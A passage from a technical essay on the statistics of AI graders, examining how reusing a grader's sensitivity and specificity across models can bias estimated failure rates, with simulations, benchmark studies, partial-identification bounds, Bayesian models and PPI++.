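Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models, A and B, where B was 5 percentage points more accurate than A. On each model, the grader's sensitivity equaled its specificity, but its J was higher on B than on A.

One set of simulations varied J on model A while keeping the difference in J between the models at 0.05. Even at moderate values of J, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely, and coverage worsened as J fell. The raw difference in flagged rates was biased at every value of J, but only slightly at the highest ones.

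The other set kept J on model A at 0.3 and raised the difference in J from 0 to 0.3. Even with no difference, the raw comparison was badly biased because the grader was so weak. The shared correction's bias grew steadily as the difference increased. At a difference of 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw comparison, so the developer would have done better not to correct.

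A calculation with similar values shows how this happens. Let model A fail on 50% of its outputs and model B on 45%, and use model A's error rates for both:

| Difference in J | Gap in flagged rates | Corrected gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 5.0 points | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 2.0 points | 6.7 points | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 8.3 points | 5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.0 points | 10.0 points | 5 points |

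As the grader becomes better at judging model B, the raw gap moves closer to the true gap, while dividing by 0.3 makes the corrected gap overshoot it by more. In this calculation, the corrected gap becomes less accurate than the raw gap once the difference exceeds about 0.16.

Failure rates near 50% favour the shared correction. When sensitivity and specificity change by the same amount, the error in the new model's failure rate is −(1 − 2π)·ΔJ/(2J), which is zero at π = 50%. If the models instead failed on 10% and 5% of their outputs, a difference of 0.3 would give an impossible corrected gap of 50 points.

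Fiedler also corrected each model with its own error rates. This avoided much of the systematic bias, but the estimates were often too noisy to match those from PPI++. PPI++ also used labels from each model, and its coverage stayed close to 95% in both sets of simulations. The simulations favoured such model-specific methods because the data satisfied their assumptions. Fiedler's tests on benchmark questions were harder, and included a case where a shared correction gave high confidence in the wrong model.

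## Do graders' error rates really differ from model to model?

A grader can have very different error rates on two models that answer the same questions. Fiedler showed this by testing the shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every corrected failure rate with the true one.

### Two models, the same questions

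Two models of similar ability, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, answered questions in mathematics, biology, law and engineering. Two other models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers. Each grader saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not its final choice, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer.

Each subject had between 717 and 1,290 usable questions. Fiedler set aside a random third for calibration and tested on the rest. Qwen stood in for an old model whose outputs already had labels, and Gemma 3 for a new model without labels. The questions, the grader and its prompt were the same for both, so any real difference in error rates must come from the answers.

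In this table, as elsewhere, a wrong answer counts as the failure:

| Subject | Grader | Sensitivity, Qwen → Gemma 3 | Specificity, Qwen → Gemma 3 | Change in J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.569 → 0.509 | 0.947 → 0.887 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.752 → 0.764 | 0.919 → 0.878 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.395 → 0.348 | 0.988 → 0.746 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
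| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.553 → 0.435 | 0.975 → 0.746 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.342 → 0.279 | 0.842 → 0.862 | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) |
| Law | Gemma 4 | 0.637 → 0.624 | 0.850 → 0.768 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.796 → 0.637 | 0.650 → 0.705 | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 0.915 → 0.891 | 0.512 → 0.475 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) |

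The largest change is in biology. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The 95% interval for that fall runs from 18 to 31 percentage points, so chance can't explain it. The specificity of Gemma 4, another grader, fell almost as far, to the same value, which suggests that the cause is Gemma 3's answers and not a quirk of one grader.

Fiedler does not investigate what about the answers caused the difference. Gemma 3 may have more often reached the right choice in biology with thin or muddled reasoning. The graders had instructions to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, so they would have flagged such answers even though the answer key counts them as correct.

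In the other three subjects, the interval for the change in J includes zero. This is weak evidence that the error rates are stable, because J can change little even when sensitivity and specificity change. In mathematics, Mistral Large's specificity fell by 6 points (interval 2 to 10). In engineering, its sensitivity fell by 16 points (interval 7 to 25), while its specificity rose by about 5. J was also lower on Gemma 3 in all eight rows. The rows are not independent, since both graders read the same answers, but the pattern suggests that Gemma 3 was generally harder to grade.

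### What reuse did to Gemma 3's failure rate

Fiedler then corrected Gemma 3's flagged rate with the error rates measured on Qwen:

| Subject | Grader | True failure rate | Flagged rate | Corrected with Qwen's error rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 26% | 22% | 33% (26–43%) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 26% | 29% | 31% (25–38%) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 23% | 30% | 76% (56–100%) |
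| Biology | Gemma 4 | 23% | 33% | 58% (45–77%) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 67% | 28% | 65% (35–100%) |
| Law | Gemma 4 | 67% | 52% | 76% (64–90%) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 61% | 52% | 39% (22–53%) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 61% | 76% | 63% (49–75%) |

When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the raw figure was 7 points too high and the corrected one 52 points too high. The correction subtracts Qwen's false-positive rate of about 1% from Gemma 3's flagged rate of 30% and divides by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gives roughly 76%. But most of the flags on Gemma 3 were false alarms, because the grader flagged a quarter of that model's correct answers. With the measured changes in Se and Sp, the error formula from the previous section accounts for about 46 of the 52 points.

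Sampling noise accounts for the rest, and it can cause large errors by itself when J is this low. Qwen's failure rate in biology, corrected with Qwen's own labels, came out at 42%, with an interval of 30% to 62% that just missed the true rate of 28%. So a developer with a grader this weak would have had trouble even without changing models.

In five of the eight rows, the corrected rate was further from the truth than the raw one. The three exceptions are the two law rows and engineering with Gemma 4, where the raw rate was off by 15 to 39 points, so even a poor correction could improve on it. The best-looking of these, law with Mistral Large, was luck. J was below 0.2 on both models, the interval ran from 35% to 100%, and correcting with Gemma 3's own error rates would have given 98%.

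The results for engineering with Mistral Large show why a developer shouldn't rely on J to decide whether reusing error rates is safe. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose. These changes partly cancelled in J, and the interval for the change in J included zero. But both changes lowered the corrected failure rate, which came out 22 points too low.

The same thing could happen in the running example. If the grader's sensitivity were 2 points lower on the updated model and its specificity 2 points higher, J would still be 0.81, but the corrected rate would be 2.5 points below the true rate of 2.8%.

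### A confident answer in the wrong direction

Gemma 3 failed slightly less often than Qwen in all four subjects, though in mathematics their failure rates were nearly equal, at 26.2% and 26.5%. Mistral Large flagged 22.4% of Gemma 3's answers and 17.8% of Qwen's, a gap of 4.6 points in the wrong direction. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.516 widened the gap to 8.9 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 15.6. With Gemma 4 as the grader, the gap was 5.7 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.6. A developer using either grader would have confidently reported that Gemma 3 was the worse model.

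Fiedler traces most of this to the changes in Mistral Large's error rates. Sensitivity and specificity each fell by 6 points, but the change in specificity had the larger effect because about three-quarters of the answers were correct. Fiedler calculates that the two changes together added about 5.4 points to Gemma 3's corrected rate, out of a total error of 7.3 points. That is a modest error for a single failure rate but many times the true gap between the models.

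In biology, the true gap was 4.8 points in Gemma 3's favour, but the shared correction made Gemma 3 look worse by 33 points with one grader and 22 with the other. Neither interval came near zero. In engineering, Mistral Large's estimate of the gap was in the right direction, but it was 21 points when the true gap was 1.2.

Fiedler concludes that models should share a correction only if the interval for the change in J includes zero, but that this condition is not sufficient. Because of how the errors add up, it would be safer to require that the intervals for the changes in sensitivity and specificity each include zero. Mathematics with Gemma 4 would have passed even this test, since neither change was statistically clear, yet the result was still in the wrong direction.

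It is unclear how far this applies to model updates. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 come from different developers, Google and Alibaba, so their answers may differ more than those of two successive versions from one developer. The graders were also weak, with J between 0.09 and 0.67, and a stronger grader would have magnified the mismatches less. The study does show that error rates cannot be assumed to be stable, even when the prompts, the grader and the definition of failure are the same.

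### Graders of harmful content

Safety graders decide whether a reply is harmful, which takes more judgement than deciding whether an exam answer is right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on four open-weight models' replies to harmful requests and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used safety graders.

The comparison used balanced data, with as many harmful replies as harmless ones for each combination of model and test condition. The graders did little better than chance on average, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the reply. In one condition, the grader called the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of replies from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With balanced data, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so these figures correspond to J values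 of −0.10 and 0.16. Overall, replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade.

The 13-point difference is suggestive at best. With an average of about 137 balanced replies per combination, it is a little over two standard errors, and it is one of many differences Schwinn and colleagues could have picked out.

The way they chose replies for labelling is a more serious limitation. They first ran another grader, StrongREJECT, on every reply and had people label only the ones it flagged, because labelling the many obvious refusals would have used up the budget. People judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) to be harmful. The other 78% were false alarms, which are probably much harder to grade than ordinary harmless replies.

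Suppose, for example, that StrongREJECT flags 30 of 1,000 harmless replies, and a second grader passes half of those 30 and 99% of the other 970. The second grader's specificity is 97.5%, but an audit of only the 30 flagged replies would estimate it at 50%. The audit can also misestimate sensitivity, because it contains none of the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

The audit therefore can't supply the Se and Sp that a correction needs. It also doesn't cleanly show that they vary between models, because StrongREJECT may itself make different mistakes on different models. In that case, people would have labelled harder replies from some models than others.

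*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a grader's error rates on replies from several models combined. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often models produce harmful content in response to prompts designed to get round their safeguards. Compared with human labels, the grader missed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones, so Se was 0.836 and Sp was 0.621.

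The benchmark scores each model relative to a reference model, which removes some of the error that all models share. Maple and colleagues warn that grader error may also vary across models, in which case it would not cancel. They don't publish error rates for individual models. But three of the eight models were flagged less often on the adversarial prompts than on plain ones, and they list grader error as one possible reason.

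Their published figures show that the measured error rates do not fit the benchmark itself. A grader with Se = 0.836 and Sp = 0.621 would flag at least 37.9% of replies, even if none were harmful. On the benchmark, it flagged 11.1% of replies to plain requests and 18.7% of replies to adversarial ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula would turn these into failure rates of −59% and −42%.

Either specificity was much higher on the benchmark than on the labelled replies, or sensitivity was much lower. The labelled replies came from 12 models and 15 underlying requests, while the benchmark used eight models and 264 requests. The difference in error rates may be due to the change of models or to the change of requests.

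*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) has a similar problem. Mu ran six graders on two human-labelled data sets, and the best grader wrongly flagged 5.8% of acceptable replies in one set and 3.9% in the other. One set had replies from four models and the other had replies from a single different model. But the sets also had different prompts, and only one included refusals, so we can't tell how much of the difference in false alarm rates came from the models.

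### The Chatbot Arena results

Lee and colleagues found good coverage on Chatbot Arena, but for each of the six models, they calibrated on a random part of that model's own comparisons and tested on the rest. Their result is therefore not evidence that error rates measured on one model apply to another.

A random split gives both parts the same error rates, apart from chance differences. The intervals would therefore have performed just as well even if the grader had behaved completely differently on each of the six models. In the running example, a developer who calibrated on a random part of the updated model's outputs would get a corrected rate of about 2.8%, regardless of how Se and Sp had changed.

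To test reuse on these data, someone would have to measure the grader's error rates on one model's comparisons, use them to correct another model's win rate, and compare the corrected rate with the human votes. The votes already exist, so this would need no new labelling.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also splits each set of comparisons at random, so its coverage results have the same limitation. It does list the graders' error rates separately for three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, in which Claude Opus 4 faced different opponents:

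| Claude's opponent | GPT-4o-mini: Claude's losses recognised | GPT-4o-mini: Claude's wins recognised | GPT-5.2: Claude's losses recognised | GPT-5.2: Claude's wins recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 69% | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 81% | 64% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44% | 70% | 50% | 64% |

If a loss counts as a failure, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 depending on the opponent. GPT-5.2's J is 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.14 against the other two. Correcting one row with error rates from another could therefore produce a badly wrong failure rate.

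However, each row comes from only 41 to 49 votes, split between wins and losses. The largest gap in the table, between 74% and 44%, is about 2.3 standard errors, and a gap that large is unsurprising among so many comparisons. People also used their own prompts, so the prompts differed as well as the opponents. The table is consistent with large differences between models but has too few votes to establish them.

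### The same graders on different sets of images

A study of image labels shows how much a corrected rate can change when the calibration data change but the graders stay the same. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) estimated how many images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection that image classifiers find difficult, have a wrong label. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined about 5,090 of the images whose true labels were unknown. Guo counted an image as mislabelled if both models flagged it, which they did for 35.6% of the images.

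Guo had measured the pair's error rates on four sets of images with known labels, and corrected the 35.6% with each in turn. The results ran from 42% to 87%. Guo also tried the four calibrations on a sample of ImageNet-Hard images for which human relabelling had already given the answer, 32.4%. The table shows both sets of results. Its specificities, and the 74% and 43% in the fourth column, follow from the precision and recall that Guo published:

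| Images used for calibration | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate, true rate unknown | Corrected rate, true rate 32.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 0.47 | 0.97 | 74% | 32.4% |
| Images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 0.66 | 0.86 | 42% | 5.8% |
| Images picked by ImageNet-Hard's selection rule | 0.72 | 0.92 | 43% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet-Hard images with known labels | 0.40 | 0.94 | 87% | 32.5% |

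The last row does well in the final column only because Guo measured those error rates on practically the same images. In the other three rows, error rates measured on random images gave the right answer, and those measured on the two sets of difficult images gave answers that were far too low. This would have been hard to predict from how the sets were chosen, because ImageNet-Hard consists of difficult images and calibrating on other difficult images would have seemed more careful.

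Guo had one person label a sample of 200 of the images with unknown labels, without seeing the models' verdicts. Of the 143 images the annotator could decide, 41% had a wrong label, or 57% after allowing for the annotator's mistakes on test images. Given the uncertainty, both figures are compatible with the range of 42% to 87%, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

Corrected rates can also be wrong when the calibrations agree. On another collection, ImageNet-A, the two models flagged 4.0% of images, and all four calibrations gave corrected rates between 0% and 3%. The annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images that could be decided, with an interval of 5% to 16%. The models had caught only one of the 14 errors the annotator found. Their sensitivity was far lower on ImageNet-A than on any of the four calibration sets, so all four corrected rates were too low.

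These differences are between sets of images, not between models that write text. They are relevant because sensitivity ranged from 0.07 to 0.72 even though the graders and their instructions stayed the same, as they do when a developer updates a model.

### What a test of stability would need

None of these studies measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity on successive versions of one model, which is the case a developer faces. Fiedler's design could easily be extended to this case. Both versions would answer the same questions, the same grader would judge their answers, and an answer key would supply the true labels. This would take almost no human labour, but error rates that are stable on exam questions might not be stable on open-ended requests.

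For failures without an answer key, people would have to label a random sample of outputs from each version, including outputs that the grader passed. They should not know which version wrote an output, in case that affects how strictly they judge it. Sensitivity is the harder of the two rates to compare because it requires enough failures from both versions. In a preliminary table in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a grader missed 29 of 92 failures on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its miss rate on Claude Opus 4.7 could not be calculated because that model produced no failures.

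The sample also has to be large enough to detect the changes that matter, which for specificity can be as small as one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the running example, a developer would need labels for roughly 4,000 to 5,000 acceptable outputs from each version. Fiedler's calibration sets had a few hundred answers per model, which is enough to detect a 24-point fall but not a change of one or two points.

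A developer who labelled 5,000 random outputs of the updated model could estimate its failure rate by counting the failures among them. At a true rate of 2.8%, that estimate would have a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, compared with 1.34 for the transported correction. For a single update, showing that the error rates are stable therefore takes more labels than measuring the failure rate directly.

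## What range of failure rates is defensible without labels from the new model?

A developer with no labels from the new model can measure only its flagged rate, and many different failure rates could produce the same flagged rate. Take the update that removed mostly blatant failures, after which the grader flags 4.48% of outputs. Each of these combinations would produce that figure:

| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
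|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 0.955 |
| 1.8% | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 2.8% | 0.557 | 0.97 |
| 4.7% | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.996 |

The transported correction gives 1.8% because it assumes the old error rates, while the true rate in the example is 2.8%. Grading more outputs would not help to choose between the rows, since every row gives the same flagged rate. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) makes the same point about disease tests, where the number of positive results cannot determine prevalence, sensitivity and specificity all at once.

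Economists use *partial identification* for such problems. The analyst states limits on the unknown quantities and reports every answer that fits both the data and the limits. Stoye (2020) used it to estimate how many people had caught the coronavirus early in the pandemic, in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*.

### From limits to a range

Suppose the developer is willing to say that the grader's sensitivity on the new model is between 0.55 and 0.90, and its specificity between 0.96 and 0.98. For a given flagged rate, a higher sensitivity means fewer missed failures, so the corrected rate falls. A higher specificity means fewer false alarms among the flags, so the corrected rate rises. The lowest possible failure rate therefore combines the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity, and the highest does the reverse:

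lowest: (0.0448 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.6%

highest: (0.0448 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.55 + 0.98 − 1) = 4.7%

If the limits are right, the true rate is between 0.6% and 4.7%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for most of that range, even though the limits for specificity are only 2 points apart and those for sensitivity are 35 points apart. With sensitivity fixed at 0.84, the range would still be 0.6% to 3.0%. With specificity fixed at 0.97, it would be 1.7% to 2.8%.

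A developer who assumes only that sensitivity is at least 0.55 gets a much wider range. The failure rate could be as high as 4.48% / 0.55 = 8.1% if specificity were perfect, because every flag would then be a real failure. It could also be zero, if every flag were a false alarm. To rule out zero, the developer would also need a lower limit on specificity above 0.955, the share of outputs that the grader passed.

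Stoye assumed for simplicity that coronavirus tests had perfect specificity, though he notes that the Rogan–Gladen formula extends his bounds to imperfect tests. Making the same assumption here, with sensitivity between 0.55 and 0.90, would give a range of 5.0% to 8.1%, which excludes the true rate.

The calculation also allows sensitivity to be at its highest while specificity is at its lowest, and the reverse. If the developer knew that the two rise and fall together, because the new outputs are either easier or harder to grade overall, the range would shrink to between 0.9% and 2.8%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) finds a link of this general kind for medical tests, and proves that ignoring it makes the bounds on prevalence strictly wider. With a grader, though, the opposite pattern is hard to rule out. If the grader is more lenient toward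 the new model's outputs, sensitivity falls while specificity rises, the combination that gives 4.7%.

### How far would the error rates have to move?

People may disagree about the limits, so it is also useful to work backwards from a claim. Suppose the developer wants to say that the failure rate is below some threshold T. Setting π = T in the mixing equation and solving for sensitivity gives the *breakdown value*, the sensitivity at which the claim stops being true:

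Se = [p − (1 − Sp)(1 − T)] / T

For a flagged rate of 4.48%, the breakdown values are:

| Specificity on the new model | "Below 3%" fails at | "Below 5%" fails at | "Below 10%" fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | any sensitivity | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | any sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.45 |

If specificity is still 0.97, sensitivity would have to fall from 0.84 to 0.52 for the true failure rate to reach 3%, and to 0.33 for it to reach 5%. At 0.33, the grader would miss two-thirds of failures instead of one in six.

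The claim of "below 3%" is weaker than that row suggests. It would be false if specificity rose by one percentage point, to 0.98, and sensitivity stayed at its old value of 0.84.

### Adding sampling error

So far, the flagged rate has been exact. A simple way to allow for sampling error is to calculate a 95% interval for it, then use the lower end of that interval to find the lowest failure rate and the upper end to find the highest:

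| Graded outputs | 95% interval for the flagged rate | Range of failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.6–5.4% | 0–6.4% |
| 20,000 | 4.2–4.8% | 0.2–5.2% |
| Unlimited | 4.48% | 0.6–4.7% |

If the limits on Se and Sp are right, this range includes the true rate at least 95% of the time. Unlike the interval around a transported correction, it never narrows to a single wrong value as the number of outputs grows.

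The limits need to allow for sampling error in the old calibration set. In the running example, the old specificity of 0.97 came from 300 labelled non-failures and has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Limits of 0.96 and 0.98 are only one standard error either side, which leaves no room for a real change in specificity. Widening them to 0.95 and 0.99 would raise the top of the range from 4.7% to 6.4%, even with unlimited AI grading. More labels from the old model would help by making the estimate of the old specificity more precise.

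### Where the limits can come from

One basis for the range is how much the grader's error rates have varied between earlier models. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper on "boundedly bad" judges, tested two small language models that sorted online comments into toxic and acceptable. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, graded whether they had done so correctly. On one set of comments, the grader's specificity was 0.947 for one model and 0.937 for the other. On another set, it was 0.915 and 0.874. Sensitivity differed by only 1 point between the models on each set.

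A developer who allowed specificity to move by 1 point either way would have covered the change in the first set but not in the second. In Fiedler's biology questions, specificity fell by 24 points between two models. Neither comparison used successive versions of one model, which may differ less.

The developer can also limit the range by using the grader's error rates on each kind of output in the old calibration set. In the running example, sensitivity stays between 0.40 and 0.95 whatever the mix of blatant and subtle failures, and specificity stays between 0.78 and 0.98 whatever the mix of plain answers and long cautionary refusals. With 4.48% of outputs flagged, these limits give a failure rate between 0% and 6.5%. This method requires no guess about the new mix, but it assumes that the grader's error rates on each kind haven't changed and that no new kinds have appeared. It also relies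 on small samples, since only 20 of the 100 labelled failures were subtle.

Otherwise, the developer has to rely on expert judgement, such as that of reviewers who have read many of the old model's failures and some of the new model's outputs. Stoye explains why such judgements should be about sensitivity and specificity rather than how often a given verdict is right. He was responding to Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, who had assumed that between 60% and 90% of people with a negative coronavirus test were truly uninfected. Under that assumption, the estimated range for the infection rate would be 10% to 40% even if nobody tested positive. When 10% of tests were positive, the assumption also implied that the tests caught between 22% and 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far below any plausible figure.

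The same thing would happen if a developer assumed that at least 1% of the outputs a grader passes are failures. With only 4.48% of outputs flagged, the new model's minimum failure rate would be nearly 1%, however good the model was. Limits on sensitivity restrict the failure rate only when the developer combines them with the flagged rate.

### Modelling the variation between versions

Hard limits treat every value inside them as possible and every value outside as impossible. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* replaces them with probabilities. Gelman and Carpenter used one to reanalyse the Santa Clara antibody survey. They had 13 earlier studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity, but none from the survey site itself. They assumed that each study j had its own sensitivity, drawn from a bell curve on the log-odds scale:

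log[Seⱼ / (1 − Seⱼ)] ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Specificity has a similar curve with its own μ, the typical value, and σ, which measures how much specificity varies from study to study. The survey's sensitivity and specificity are further draws from the same curves. A transported correction assumes that both σ's are zero, which would make the error rates identical everywhere.

Bayesian models need a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Gelman and Carpenter first used a weak prior for σ that allowed a lot of variation:

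| Prior for σ | 95% interval for the survey's sensitivity | 95% interval for the infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (scale 1) | 0.07–1.00 | 0–16% |
| Stronger (scale 0.3) | 0.62–0.96 | 0.1–2.1% |

An infection rate of 16% is hard to believe when only 1.5% of people tested positive. The weak prior allowed this rate because three studies were too few to rule out a very large σ, and therefore a test that missed almost every infection at this site. Gelman and Carpenter found that implausible and chose the stronger prior. Both rows use the same data, so the narrower interval came entirely from the choice of prior.

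Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, list the three studies' detection results: 78 of 85 infections (92%), 27 of 37 (73%) and 25 of 35 (71%). They also measured how much the estimated infection rate responds to small changes in the weight given to the prior and to the data. Under the weak prior, the estimate was about eight times as sensitive to the prior.

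To apply this to a grader, each earlier model version with its own calibration set takes the place of a study. The new version takes the place of the survey, with a flagged rate but no labels. Most developers would have few earlier versions. Suppose that the grader's sensitivity was 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88 on the last three. A standard prediction interval, calculated on the log-odds scale, shows how much this reveals about the next version. The other rows keep the same average and spread but change the number of versions:

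| Earlier versions | 95% range for sensitivity on the next version | Highest failure rate if specificity is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02–1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.46–0.97 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.63–0.94 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.68–0.92 | 2.3% |

With two versions, the only evidence about the spread is a single difference, which could be small by chance. Labelling more outputs from those two versions would make that difference more precise but would not provide a second one. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because it treats each earlier sensitivity as exact. If each came from 100 labelled failures, chance alone could plausibly explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.88, so the developer could not tell whether the true sensitivity varied.

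More versions help only if the next update resembles the earlier ones. The running example's new sensitivity of 0.557 is within the range based on three versions but outside those based on five and ten. If none of the earlier updates had changed the mix of failures as much as this one did, relying on them would have made the developer too confident.

### Combining limits with a few human labels

Shen and colleagues propose *constrained maximum likelihood*, which also starts from limits on the grader's error rates. It uses these limits to improve an estimate based on a small number of human labels on outputs from the model under evaluation, so it does not suit a developer who has no such labels.

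The labelled outputs fall into four groups, whose expected shares are:

- flagged failures: π·Se
- missed failures: π·(1 − Se)
- false alarms: (1 − π)·(1 − Sp)
- correctly passed outputs: (1 − π)·Sp

The unlabelled outputs add only the rate at which the grader flags them, which should follow the mixing equation. The method finds the values of π, Se and Sp that make all these counts most probable, while keeping Se and Sp within the stated limits. Without limits, its results were almost the same as those of PPI++.

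Most of the experiments used 50 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, and repeated each simulation 2,000 times. When the limits were centred on the grader's true error rates, the constrained method had a lower mean squared error than PPI++ or a Rogan–Gladen correction based on the same 50 labels. The advantage was largest when the limits were tight, human labels were few or the grader was poor. The constrained method also had the lower error on the toxic comments and on replies from the language model Alpaca-7B that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

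Shen and colleagues then tested limits centred on wrong values. Limits of 5% either side could make the method as inaccurate as PPI++ or worse, while limits of 15% were more robust. These percentages are relative to the error rate, so for a grader with a false-positive rate of 3%, even the 15% limits would keep specificity between 0.9655 and 0.9745, a much narrower range than the one used above. The estimates were least accurate when the assumed sensitivity was too high and the assumed specificity too low, or the reverse, because the two mistakes then push the estimate in the same direction.

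They also tried limits taken from a different set of comments. In one case the borrowed specificity was 0.874 and the true one was 0.937. The constrained method did slightly worse than PPI++ with narrow limits and better with wider ones. These tests changed only the comments, not the model or grader, so they don't show how well limits from one model apply to its successor.

When failures are rare, a few human labels can do little to correct wrong limits on Se and Sp. Suppose the true failure rate is 2.8%, and the developer fixes Se and Sp at their old values of 0.84 and 0.97, the tightest limits possible. The developer has 10,000 graded outputs and 50 human-labeled outputs from the new model. Only one or two of the 50 would be failures. In the formulas that Shen and colleagues derive, the grader's 10,000 verdicts outweigh the human labels so heavily that the labels would move the estimate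 only from 1.83% to about 1.85%.

Another version of the method calculates the limits from the human labels instead of borrowing them from an earlier model. This adds no new information about the grader, and the estimates can be very inaccurate when failures are rare. In a simulation with a true failure rate of 1%, 100 human labels, and a grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, the root mean squared error was 7.7 percentage points. The average estimate was 1.8%, so a few runs with very large errors probably caused most of the error.

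### Are such wide ranges any use?

One objection is that a range of 0.6% to 4.7% is too wide to guide a decision, since its top is nearly eight times its bottom. The range also depends on the choice of limits, so a developer who wanted a favourable result could choose limits that produce it.

The single figure of 1.8% is more precise than the range only because it assumes that the grader's error rates did not change at all. That assumption is also a choice of limits, and a much stronger one. Publishing the breakdown values alongside the range lets readers check whether a claim holds under limits they find plausible, which makes a convenient choice harder to hide.

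The range still supports some claims. With 2,000 graded outputs, its top is 6.4%, which is below the old model's 95% interval, whose lower end is 7.1%. The developer can therefore say that the update reduced failures, if the stated limits hold. Showing that the new rate is below 5% would take about 57,000 graded outputs, which may be feasible because it needs no human labels. Stoye's ranges were also wide, but by mid-April 2020 they were narrow enough to show that the coronavirus was killing a larger share of infected people in Italy than influenza does, contrary to speculation at the time.

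Under these limits, the developer can't support the claim that the new model fails on fewer than 3% of its outputs, even though it is true, because the range extends to 4.7%. Having the grader label more outputs would not lower the top of the range. To support the claim, the developer would need better evidence about the grader's error rates on the new model, or human labels from that model.

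## How much does a small labelled sample from the new model help?

The simplest way to use human labels from the new model is to estimate the failure rate without the grader. Reviewers label n outputs chosen at random and calculate the fraction that fail. This estimate is right on average even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity have changed, and its variance is π(1 − π)/n.

It does not take many labels to match a transported correction whose error rates are out of date. In the running example, the update removed mostly blatant failures, and the corrected rate came out at 1.8%, which is 0.98 points below the true 2.8%. Setting the variance of the count equal to the square of that error gives the break-even number of labels:

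n = 0.028 × 0.972 / 0.00978² ≈ 285

If specificity also rose by one point, the error would be 2.18 points, and about 57 labels would do as well. The break-even number of labels is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so doubling the error cuts that number to a quarter. Shen and colleagues derive a threshold for their own method when Se and Sp are fixed at wrong values, and it shrinks in the same way.

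These figures ignore sampling error in the transported correction. With 2,000 graded outputs and the 400 old labels, including that error lowers the break-even from 285 new labels to about 100, and from 57 to about 42. Even if the grader's error rates had not changed, about 150 random labels from the new model would match the correction.

A small sample can match a poor estimate and still be imprecise. A count from 57 labels has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and about one such sample in five would contain no failures. But the count's confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If reviewers found 8 failures in 285 outputs, an exact 95% interval would run from about 1.2% to 5.5%, whereas the interval for a correction based on the earlier model's error rates can narrow around the wrong value.

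### Four estimates from the same labels

The developer also has the grader's verdicts on many unlabelled outputs. One way to use them is to re-estimate Se and Sp from the new labels and apply Rogan–Gladen. The others are prediction-powered inference (PPI) and its refinement PPI++, which take the labelled failure rate and add λ times the difference between the flagged rates of the unlabelled and labelled outputs. A plain count is the case λ = 0, and PPI sets λ = 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed the λ that minimises the variance. For N unlabelled and n labelled outputs, this is

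λ = [N/(N + n)] · J·π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)]

In practice, the developer estimates this λ from the data.

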